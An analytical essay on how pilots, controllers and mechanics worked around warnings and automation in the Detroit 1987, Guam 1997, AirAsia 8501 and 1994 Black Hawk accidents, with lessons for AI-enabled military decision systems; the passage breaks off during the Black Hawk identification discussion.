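# Operator workarounds in military and aviation accidents, and what they show about AI-enabled decision systems

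## What counts as a workaround, and what accident reports can show

A workaround is a deliberate, unofficial way of getting a task done when a machine or written procedure obstructs the task or doesn't work. Pilots, sailors, missile crews and mechanics use them. They silence a warning that keeps sounding for no reason, reset a computer in flight, choose a setting with fewer safeguards because the safer one is slow, or keep using equipment they know is faulty. Some workarounds have prevented harm, but others have led to deaths, either directly or by hiding a fault from the people who could have fixed it.

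Armed forces now also use AI-enabled decision systems, in which machine-learning software ranks, recommends or selects actions that people then approve or carry out. There is a longer record of how people improvise around older, simpler equipment, and much of it comes from accidents.

### A false wind in the flight computer

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. The task may be sensing, warning, deciding or acting, so a stall warning is automation just as an autopilot is. In *Enough Fluff*, a conference paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kaliardos (2022) argues that the word means little unless the function is named. An airliner may have hundreds of functions, some manual and some automatic, and no single label fits them all. He also objects to "human-machine teaming", the usual term for people and automation sharing a task and depending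 on each other to do it, because calling a machine "aware" or "trusting" does not tell an engineer what it is supposed to do. His complaint is fair, and it applies to accidents too. Saying "the automation failed" does not explain an accident unless we know which function failed or got in the way.

An operator is anyone who works with the automation in service, including pilots, mechanics and commanders. A procedure is the written method that designers or the organisation expect operators to follow for a task. Any departure from it, deliberate or not, is a deviation, and a workaround is one kind of deviation.

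An airliner's flight management computer uses the route and forecast winds to calculate where the aircraft should start its descent. If a controller wants the aircraft to descend sooner, entering the change properly can take many keystrokes at a busy time, so a pilot may instead enter a tailwind that does not exist. Because an aircraft with a tailwind covers more ground as it descends, the computer then moves the start of the descent earlier. No manual recommends this. Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed 1,268 airline pilots and found that difficult instructions from controllers during descent and approach were the most common reason for working around the automation, in a study reprinted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999).

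Small changes to the story would make it something other than a workaround. If the pilot means to type 24 knots and types 42, that is a slip, an action that doesn't match the intention. If he types the false wind in order to damage the flight, that is sabotage. If the cabin loses pressure and the crew dives without waiting for permission, the rules allow it. US regulations let the pilot in command depart from any flight rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and other countries have similar provisions. If the pilot switches to a more basic descent mode (a mode is a setting that changes what the same control or system does), and the airline's manual permits that, he is using ordinary discretion. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, a study of hospital payment systems, likewise treats adjustment within set limits as normal work and reserves the term "workaround"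 for improvisation beyond them.

Much of the careful thinking about how to define a workaround comes from hospitals. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that fewer than a third defined the word. They define a workaround as behaviour that may differ from what the organisation prescribes or intends, and that gets round a real or perceived obstacle to reach a goal. They exclude malicious violations and hold that a workaround can help safety as well as harm it. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* describes, for instance, how doctors sometimes order a drug they know to be wrong because the resulting alert will suggest the right one, a trick much like the false wind.

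*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* excludes temporary adaptations made while a system is down. That restriction suits a study of daily hospital routine, but it does not carry over well to an aircraft or a missile battery, where the improvisation that matters may happen once, in the minutes after the equipment fails.

Accident investigators use harsher terms. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) classify the causes of accidents, using a scheme they developed from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined with army, air force and civil data. They divide unsafe acts into errors and violations, and define violations as wilful disregard of the rules. A violation is "routine" when it is habitual and supervisors tolerate it, and "exceptional" when it is an isolated act that management would not condone. The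 false wind would be a routine violation if half the airline's pilots used it, even though they were trying to obey a controller. An invented solution to a problem that no procedure covers would be classed as an error if it failed. The scheme therefore splits workarounds between two categories and groups them with very different acts, such as flying under a bridge, which is also a violation. Its most useful feature for studying workarounds is that an investigator who finds a routine violation must look further up the chain of command for the people who let it pass.

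### Why operators improvise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why automated systems still depend on people. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may not make up a sensible job. Mostly, the operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

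Taking over manual control requires practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Experienced operators can lose this skill after long periods of only monitoring, and they are likely to have to take over when something is already wrong. They also need a feel for what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this, but an operator just summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

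Watching is no easier; experiments on vigilance have shown that even a well-motivated person cannot attend properly for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985, near the end of a tiring flight from Taipei. The autopilot kept countering the resulting roll. The captain, with his hands off the controls, missed the few signs that the autopilot was reaching its limit, and the aircraft dropped. He regained control at 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco.

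Written instructions cannot cover every fault, so the organisation relies on operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She read this as a matter of skill and self-respect, since people who can still run the plant by hand know they could take over.

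Her five-page paper contains more argument than measurement, and most of its examples come from process plants. But the worry about fading skill has lasted. Thirty years later, the loss of pilots' knowledge and skills was still one of the main themes of *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, the 2013 report of a working group on flight-deck automation.

Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined" in the manual from "work as done" on the job. In a small example from Kaliardos, airlines that tried to write their policies around fixed levels of automation often had to revise them to match how crews actually flew. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to the whole profession. Engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variation in how people work, yet few of these remedies would work if people did not adapt to circumstances.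 This seems right, but it doesn't mean that practice is better than the manual wherever the two differ, since a rule may guard against something that no one on the current shift has ever seen.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the effect on the people involved, which designers and managers do, and it encourages both misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for a day or more,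 and it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose a warning catches 99 of every 100 real dangers and sounds wrongly in only 1 of every 100 safe situations. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million situations contain 100 dangers. The warning sounds for 99 of them and in about 10,000 safe situations, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. The rest are nuisance alerts, which sound when no action is needed. An operator who learns to ignore the alerts is responding sensibly to experience until a real one sounds.

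Silencing such a warning is clearly disuse. Entering a false wind doesn't fit any of the four categories well, because the pilot keeps using the computer but gives it a wrong value. Parasuraman and Riley were mainly concerned with how much people rely on automation, and a workaround may change how they rely on it without changing how much.

The last idea, the normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she expected to find managers who broke rules under pressure. But the archives showed her that the apparent violations were, as she told Times Higher Education, "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers knew that hot gas threatened the rubber seals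 in the booster rockets. They made repairs, and each safe return made the problem look more acceptable. The temperature on the morning of the launch was 36°F, and the engineers who wanted to wait for at least 53°F did not have the data to win the argument.

Vaughan found that a group can gradually move into danger while following its procedures, although people now often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" for any habitual rule-breaking. Scott Snook's "practical drift" instead describes local practice slowly moving away from written rules, though the absence of accidents encourages both processes.

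### What investigators can find out

Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts handle blame and compensation. Investigators examine the wreckage, read the flight recorders, interview survivors and colleagues, and collect maintenance logs, training records and radar data. From these they build a timeline, often test parts of it in a simulator, and publish causes and recommendations.

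The flight-data recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and control positions, and the cockpit-voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. With both, Learmount's account of the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, could describe how the crew unintentionally set the aircraft to abandon its landing, and follow their confusion until the crash. But recorders show what happened much better than they show why. A switch in the wrong position looks the same in the data whether a pilot knocked it, forgot it or moved it on purpose. Investigators can tell a slip from a workaround only from a remark on the voice recording or a colleague's testimony.

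Testimony is also limited as evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, notes in an analysis of automation incidents that people can hardly report what they were not aware of. Sheridan and Nadler add that people are subject to hindsight bias, so once they know an outcome, they remember having been surer of it than they were. Investigators also know the outcome, so the same bias can affect them. Shappell and Wiegmann concede that most investigations concentrate on the crew's last actions, while earlier failures in supervision or funding are easier to miss.

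Military inquiries vary more in purpose and are usually less open. After a serious crash, the US Air Force commonly runs two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality, looks only for ways to prevent another crash, and keeps its deliberations from the public. A separate accident board gathers evidence that lawyers and commanders can use, and releases its report. In the Army and Navy, a commander may order an investigation that establishes responsibility and recommends discipline. A sailor who tells such an investigator about an unofficial fix may be confessing to an offence, and so has good reason to say little. The military also withholds information for secrecy, often the details of sensors, software and rules of engagement that would show what the operator was working around.

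The biggest limitation applies to civil and military files alike. A workaround that ends in a crash gets an investigation, and one that ends in a normal landing usually leaves no trace. Kaliardos makes the point about human performance generally: what people contribute to safety on uneventful days is subtle, and poorly described. This makes it impossible to read risk off accident reports. By Bayes' rule,

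P(accident | workaround) / P(accident) = P(workaround | accident) / P(workaround).

The relative danger of a workaround equals its share of accident flights divided by its share of all flights. If a workaround occurred in 60% of accident flights and also in 60% of all flights, the ratio is 1, which gives no evidence that the workaround adds danger. Accident reports supply only the first share, so they cannot establish relative danger on their own. They can show, often in great detail, how a particular workaround removed a particular protection and who was in a position to notice.

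Asking five questions reveals that mechanism, and the same questions apply to a missile battery as well as to an airliner. Here are possible answers for the false wind.

- What did the automation do? It calculated where to start down, and offered no quick way to change the answer.
- What did the operators do instead? They typed in a tailwind that did not exist.
- Which safeguard did this remove or add? It removed an accurate wind from a computer that also uses the wind to predict fuel and arrival time. It added none.
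- Who knew? The two pilots did. The controller saw a normal descent, and the manufacturer saw nothing.
- What followed? Almost certainly a routine landing, so nobody filed a report and nobody redesigned the keystrokes.

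## Warnings silenced and computers reset: Detroit 1987, Guam 1997 and AirAsia 8501 in 2014

A pilot who enters a false wind leaves the computer working, but someone tired of a warning may cut its power or set it so that it almost never sounds. Disabling a warning removes the chance that people who usually ignore it will notice it when it matters.

When danger is rare, most alerts are false, and working out how often each kind sounds explains much of the temptation. Suppose 100 aircraft land at an airport each day and one approach in 100,000 is dangerously low. A ground-based warning catches 99% of the dangerous approaches and sounds wrongly on 1% of the safe ones. The chance that a given alert is real is

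P(danger | alert) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of approaches that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous approaches that set off the warning, and f is the share of safe approaches that set it off. Here that comes to 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.0099999), or about one in a thousand. The controllers hear a false alert about once a day and a real one about once every three years. Whoever disables the warning gets quiet the same day, while the cost arrives years later on average, and probably on someone else's shift.

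A more sensitive detector that caught every dangerous approach, instead of 99% of them, would still leave only about one in a thousand alerts real. For half the alerts to be real, f has to fall to roughly the level of p, which means a thousand times fewer false alerts. Designers can achieve part of that reduction by making the warning sound later or in fewer situations, but then it misses more real dangers or leaves less time to act on them. The same trade-off applies to warnings in a targeting database, which also matter in the Minab school strike of 2026.

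### Detroit: a warning without power

On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels, on the back and front edges of the wings, to get enough lift at low speed. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (one of the MD-80 family), left the ground near the end of the runway, rolled from side to side and struck a light pole 2,760 feet further on. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The survivor was a four-year-old child.

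The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) that the probable cause of the accident was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have made them check the flaps and slats. The crew had been busy because controllers had switched the airport to different runways. The first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the new, shorter runway, and the captain missed a turn on the way there.

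If the pilots pushed the throttles forward for takeoff with the flaps or slats wrongly set, the aircraft was designed to sound a horn and play a recorded voice naming the problem. The cockpit recording of the takeoff contains neither. The warning drew its power through a single circuit breaker, labelled P-40, on a panel behind the captain's seat. A circuit breaker pops out to protect an overloaded circuit, but a person can also pull it by hand. The NTSB traced the loss of power to this breaker but could not determine how it had happened.

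The crew had no sign of the loss. The warning unit monitored itself and lit a "fail" light if it found an internal fault, but its designers had not counted missing input power as a fault. When investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft, the fail lights did not come on.

The warning had apparently worked earlier that day. A Northwest first officer rode in the cockpit from Detroit to Saginaw, Michigan, before the aircraft flew back to Detroit. He reported hearing "flaps, flaps" during the taxi-in at Saginaw, just after the captain added power for a sharp turn off the runway, according to an NTSB account published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). If that memory is right, the warning system lost electrical power at some point in the two hours before the crash. The incident also shows how the system produced nuisance alerts. Throttle position triggered the warning, and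 pilots sometimes need a burst of power to taxi.

James Albright, who writes case studies of aviation accidents, notes that the NTSB raised the possibility that someone pulled the breaker to stop the noise. He says there is no evidence for this but considers it the most likely explanation. In April 1989 the manufacturer asked the NTSB to reopen the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), which relayed a Detroit News report, the company said that two days before the crash, the pilots of another MD-80 had silenced a warning by pulling its breaker, and that they may have been the pilots who later crashed.

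That would be evidence of a habit, though it came from a company with an interest in blaming the crew. The breaker may instead have failed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) had earlier relayed a report that the manufacturer warned airlines in four letters between 1981 and 1983 about unreliable breakers of this type, and that one had recently failed on another Northwest MD-80 during ground tests. Either a pulled breaker or a faulty one would have silenced the warning, so the NTSB was right not to choose between them.

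The NTSB could recommend remedies without deciding whether a person or a faulty part had cut power to the warning. In *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC*, it asked the FAA to investigate the reliability of circuit breakers and to require a change to the fail light so that it would reveal a loss of power. Northwest had required crews to test the warning when they first took over an aircraft, and this crew had done so, if at all, in Minneapolis several flights earlier. Within about two weeks of the crash, McDonnell Douglas recommended a test before every departure, and all operators of the type adopted it. The FAA then made a check before each takeoff compulsory, according to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Such a check catches a dead warning whatever cut the power.

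### Guam: a warning confined to a ring

At Guam, investigators had no doubt that someone had restricted the warning on purpose. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747-300, flew into Nimitz Hill while approaching the island's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that normally guides an aircraft's descent to the runway was out of service. The crew still had a beam for left and right guidance, but had to manage the descent themselves in steps.

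Air traffic controllers at Guam had a computer function called the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts them when radar shows an aircraft too close to the terrain. After the crash, investigators found that it could produce alerts in almost none of the airspace. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page document from the investigation, traces this to software settings that staff at Guam had prepared in March 1993 "for the purpose of eliminating numerous nuisance low altitude alerts". Under those settings, the warning worked only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

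The area of the ring is π(55² − 54²), or about 342 square nautical miles, compared with about 9,500 for the full circle out to 55 miles. The settings therefore left the warning active over less than 4% of the circle, in the part furthest from the runway. An aircraft coming in to land at 250 to 300 knots crossed the ring in less than 15 seconds, normally while still high, and flew the rest of the way without the warning. The restriction removed nearly all alerts, including the nuisance alerts.

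The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and to the first officer and flight engineer's failure to check him. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and the agency's failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a summary of the accident, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" and leaves out both the word "intentional" and the criticism of how the agency managed the system.

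The criticism of management matters because no one at Guam was improvising in a hurry. The settings had been in place for more than four years, long enough for someone to ask whether they did more harm than the problem they were meant to fix. In Detroit, a test before takeoff would have shown that the warning was not working. A controller at Guam had no such cue, because an empty alert display looked the same whether every aircraft was safe or the software was not checking them. The pilots had no way of knowing that the controllers' warning was switched off over the hill ahead.

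### AirAsia 8501: a fault that kept passing its test

In the third case, a real fault triggered the alert. The fault kept returning but posed little danger in itself. Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, left Surabaya for Singapore on 28 December 2014 and crashed into the Java Sea less than 50 minutes later, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) led the investigation, and most of what follows comes from its report, *PT. Indonesia Air Asia Airbus A320-216; PK-AXC* (2015).

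At high speed, a large movement of the rudder can overload an aircraft's structure. The A320 therefore has a rudder travel limiter, which reduces how far the rudder can move as speed rises. The two flight augmentation computers that control it also steady the aircraft's turns and calculate its safe speed range. Investigators recovered the limiter from the sea and found cracked solder on the circuit boards of both its channels. Repeated heating and cooling, as the unit was powered up and down and the aircraft climbed and descended, had fatigued the joints. Such cracks can break the electrical connection intermittently. Airbus had been working on solder fatigue in these units since 1993, and this one already had both of the resulting improvements.

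The airline's maintenance records list 23 limiter problems on this aircraft in the year before the crash, and they became more frequent towards the end. Mechanics usually reset a flight augmentation computer, either with its push-button or by pulling its circuit breakers, and then ran a test. The test usually passed, as one would expect with an intermittent fault, but each reset returned the aircraft to service unrepaired. KNKT calls this practice a "workaround solution", although it also found that the mechanics were following the troubleshooting manual.

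The limiter failed more often than even the figure of 23 suggests. On 19 December it failed 22 times over two flights, including twice during one landing approach, and the crews reset it each time as instructed. The defect log recorded these failures as a single event. The airline opened a deferred-defect entry and closed it the same day after a successful test. Under the airline's own rules, a defect reported more than once in seven flights counted as repetitive and called for a systematic effort to fix it, with the manufacturer's help if everything else failed. A technical manager at the airline's Malaysian sister company told KNKT that engineers could depart from the manual's sequence to avoid repeating the same steps without progress.

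Three days before the crash, the captain of flight 8501 was about to fly the same aircraft to Kuala Lumpur when the limiter fault message appeared. An engineer came to the cockpit, pulled and reset the breakers of both computers, and ran a test, which passed. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the problem returned. The engineer replied that he could do a reset whenever the cockpit display showed an instruction to do so. That answer was easy to misunderstand, because the displayed instructions for a limiter fault are to use the push-buttons, not the breakers.

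The message returned as the aircraft was leaving the gate. The push-buttons did not clear it, so the captain asked over the interphone whether he could pull a breaker. The engineer then saw the first officer, a different man from the one on the accident flight, leave his seat. The breaker reset failed too. The engineer replaced one of the computers, and the aircraft flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without trouble. A workshop later found no fault in the computer he had removed; the cracked solder was in the limiter.

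### What the recorder shows

The aircraft was cruising at 32,000 feet, with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. The captain had more than 20,000 hours of experience and the first officer about 2,200. The flight-data recorder captured the following sequence, in which "computer 1" and "computer 2" are the two flight augmentation computers.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded event |
|---|---|
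| 23:01:10 | Limiter fails; pilots use the two push-buttons; limiter recovers |
| 23:09:32 | Same again |
| 23:13:41 | Same again |
| 23:15:36 | Limiter fails a fourth time; a different pattern follows |
| 23:16:28 | Computer 1 loses electrical power |
| 23:16:39 | Power returns to computer 1, but its functions do not |
| 23:16:44 | Computer 2 loses power; autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect; rudder moves 2° left; aircraft starts rolling left |
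| 23:16:54 | Power returns to computer 2, but its functions do not |
| 23:17:23 | Stall warning becomes continuous |
| 23:17:41 | Aircraft peaks at about 38,500 feet |
| 23:20:35 | Recording ends |

The gaps between the four alerts shrank from more than eight minutes to four, then to less than two. By the fourth alert, the pilots knew that the approved reset worked only temporarily.

Losing computer 1 alone had little effect. Computer 2 took over, the autopilot stayed on, and the ailerons corrected for a slight movement of the rudder. After electrical power is restored to a flight augmentation computer, a pilot must switch its push-button off and on to restart its functions, and no one did this for computer 1. It was therefore still out of action when computer 2 lost power.

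This also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. In the A320's standard flight-control mode, called Normal Law, the flight-control computers limit how far the aircraft can bank. They also limit the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so that the wing doesn't stall, or lose too much lift, even if a pilot pulls the side-stick all the way back. After the double failure the aircraft reverted to Alternate Law, in which the pilots still get a stall warning but the computers don't prevent them from stalling the aircraft.

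For nine seconds neither pilot touched the controls, while the aircraft rolled at about 6° a second to 54° left. The first officer then pulled back on his stick and moved it right, over-corrected, and rolled left again. He briefly lowered the nose when the stall warning sounded, but he pulled back for most of the next minute. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute and slowed until the wing stalled. Its recorded speed fell as low as 55 knots. It then dropped at an average of 12,000 feet a minute, with its wings roughly level and the air meeting the wing at an angle of about 40°. Normal Law is designed to prevent a stall when a pilot pulls back on the stick in this way.

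The captain's words may have made things worse. On the voice recording he repeatedly says "pull down", which could mean lowering the nose or pulling back on the stick. He also used his own stick, at times pushing it forward while the first officer pulled. On an A320 the sticks aren't linked, and the computers add the two commands, so the first officer's stronger input outweighed the captain's. A pilot can take sole control by holding down a priority button, and holding it for 40 seconds locks out the other stick. The captain pressed his twice, for two seconds and for five. A voice message announcing "dual input" would normally have alerted them, but the stall warning suppressed it.

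### What investigators inferred

The recorder did not log anyone pulling the breakers, so KNKT inferred it from several pieces of evidence that fit together well.

When a computer loses power, the recorder stops receiving its data and instead records a distinctive pattern that alternates between the lowest and highest possible values. The recorder held data from 74 flights, and the pattern from the accident matched the one from 25 December, when maintenance staff reset the same breakers on the ground. In a simulator, pulling the breakers produced the cockpit messages that the investigators expected from the accident data. The return of power to both computers is even stronger evidence of a manual reset, because a short circuit can make a breaker pop out but only a person can push it back in.

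Each computer has two breakers, one for alternating current and one for direct current. Airbus told the investigators that the rudder moves by about 2° only if someone pulls the alternating-current breaker first. In the other order, the computer shuts down at once and cannot move the rudder. The uncommanded roll may therefore have depended on which of two neighbouring breakers was pulled first, and nothing in the cockpit would have indicated to a pilot that the order mattered.

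KNKT concluded that the interruption was "likely due to" a reset of the breakers, and that the captain's experience on the ground "may have triggered" him to try it in the air. It seems close to certain to me that the breakers were pulled, but only because no other explanation accounts for the power coming back. Who pulled them is much less clear.

The breakers for computer 1 are overhead, within reach of the pilots, but those for computer 2 are on a panel behind the first officer's seat. The pilots do not discuss a breaker in the published extracts from the voice recording, so the motive is inferred from what the captain had seen three days earlier.

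It is also unclear whether he would have been breaking a rule. Airbus's quick reference handbook told crews to restrict resets in flight to a list of computers, and these two were not on it. But the handbook also said that before acting on other computers, crews must "consider and fully understand the consequences". KNKT thought a pilot could read this as permission, and that a captain who had watched the reset work on the ground might believe he understood it. No Airbus document described the consequences of pulling the two computers' breakers in flight. In Shappell and Wiegmann's terms, pulling them could be a violation or an error, depending on how one reads the handbook's instruction.

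The pilots had safer choices. The rudder and autopilot still worked with the limiter failed. The pilots could have left the fault alone or kept using the push-buttons, as other crews had done 22 times on 19 December. A cancel button could also have silenced the caution for the rest of the flight, and it worked well against a repeating limiter alert in KNKT's simulator session. But the manual reserved that button for spurious cautions, and this one was genuine. Airbus had provided no other approved way to stop a genuine alert from repeating, which made the circuit breakers more tempting.

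Even after the computers lost power, promptly correcting the roll or pushing firmly forward on the stick at the stall warning would probably have saved the aircraft. Both pilots had trained for an approaching stall, but in such exercises the nose is high. Here the aircraft fell with its nose near the horizon, and the cockpit had no display of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Neither pilot had been trained to recover an A320 from extreme attitudes. The airline cited Airbus's training manual, according to which the flight-control protections made that training unnecessary. The reset removed the protections that had justified omitting the training, which is a severe form of one of Bainbridge's ironies.

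### A system that pilots leave on

Korean Air 801 was a case of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots are especially at risk because they manoeuvre hard at low altitude and can become disoriented or pass out. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents accounted for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system entered service on F-16s in late 2014.

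The system continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override it.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the technology explains that if an automatic system constantly interferes with normal flying, pilots turn it off and lose its protection. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot. The system therefore inhibits itself when it cannot verify its sensor data, and intervenes only when a collision is imminent.

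A system that flies the recovery itself can act later than one that warns the pilot. A warning must sound early enough for a person to hear it, understand it and respond, and at that point many flight paths are still harmless. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 840 feet a second, so a warning that allows two seconds for the pilot to react must sound some 1,700 feet sooner. An automatic system can wait through that distance in case the pilot pulls up anyway. In the earlier formula, this reduces f without reducing h much. The designers also used a pilot-triggered version to work out what pilots would consider a nuisance.

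This solution suits cases where software can predict the danger to within seconds and one manoeuvre will nearly always avert it. It would not have helped with the AirAsia limiter fault, where the best response was to take no urgent action and repair the part after landing.

Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main fighter organisation, describes one save in which an instructor watched his student lose consciousness and dive, and judged that the student had less than four seconds to live. The F-16 then rolled upright and climbed away. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

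Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved by its ground collision avoidance system; one of the aircraft had two people on board. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated that figure, as a minimum, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The company gives the same count alongside fleet details from about 2019, so the total may be years out of date. It also doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly or how many pilots switch it off. The F-35 has the system too, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, which is at least consistent with pilots accepting it.

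## The Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq in 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The dead included American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. Several protections against friendly fire (an attack by a force on its own side or its allies) were missing at once, whereas the crews at Detroit and Guam each lacked one warning they needed. No friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft has killed more people since the end of the Cold War, according to TWZ's *tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* (2026).

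The helicopters and the fighters both belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which began in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. Its coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Each day, fighters had to enter this no-fly zone first and search it by radar for hostile aircraft. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft, flew over Turkey and carried controllers who tracked and directed the mission's other aircraft. It also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who represented the air commander and could stop an attack. The Army's Black Hawks took people and supplies to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, and sometimes flew on to Kurdish villages.

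### How identification friend or foe works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system for identifying friendly aircraft. The pilot selects a radar contact and transmits a query, and a transponder on the other aircraft automatically sends back a coded reply. If the reply is valid, a symbol on the pilot's display marks the aircraft as friendly. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes the four modes in which an F-15 could send queries. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, is the US Congress's audit agency, and it reviewed the military's investigations of the shootdown.

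| Mode | Purpose | On 14 April 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| I | General friendly signal, with 32 possible codes | Helicopters sent the code for outside the zone |
| II | Identifies a particular aircraft, with 4,096 possible codes | Helicopters sent the correct codes |
| III | Unencrypted signal for military and civilian aircraft | Not in use in the zone |
| IV | Encrypted; both aircraft need compatible codes | Lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second |

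A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, especially in Mode IV, because an enemy should not have the code. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft also won't reply if its transponder is broken or it is behind a mountain. How much a pilot should trust silence therefore depends on how likely friendly aircraft are to be nearby, and the F-15 pilots believed there were none. Identification also failed in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Gettysburg incident of 2024.

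Two Mode I codes were in force that day, one for inside the zone and one for outside. The F-15 pilots changed codes at the border, but the helicopter pilots did not. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code while flying in the zone, and that nobody had told them this was wrong.

The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the wrong code had prevented a Mode I reply. GAO disagreed because the lead pilot's equipment should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever the code, at the settings he said he had used on some of his attempts. The AWACS was receiving replies from the helicopters in both modes while the F-15 pilots reported none.

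Before the flight, the lead pilot had also told his wingman that they would use Modes I and IV, but the operation's rulebook, the Airspace Control Order, named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identification. His plan left out Mode II, in which the helicopters were sending the right codes.

### The second check and the visual pass

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) reconstructs the flight from the official inquiries and later books. The helicopters landed at Zakhu, then told an AWACS controller they were leaving for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The F-15s crossed the border about an hour after the helicopters first crossed it. By then mountains were blocking the helicopters' signals, and the "H" that marked them had vanished from the AWACS screens.

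Two minutes into the zone, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. He got no Mode I reply and reported the contact to the AWACS, but a controller said he had nothing at that position. The pilot then tried Mode IV. The friendly symbol appeared for about a second, then disappeared for the remaining four or five seconds. The lead pilot tried twice more and his wingman tried once, but neither got a reply. When the lead pilot reported the contact again, a controller said he now had radar returns there too, but did not mention that they might be friendly.

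Nobody has established why Mode IV failed. The board president's opinion, which GAO reprints, lists several possible causes: the pilots selected the wrong setting, the F-15s misprocessed the signals, the helicopters had the wrong codes loaded, mountains blocked the signals, or two replies sent close together garbled each other. The US Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence showed the wrong codes had been loaded. In a test a few days after the shootdown, the wingman's equipment could not display Mode IV signals, but that does not explain what the lead pilot saw. The lead pilot reported a positive Mode IV reply on the day of the shootdown, and nine days later he described it as a momentary "anomaly".

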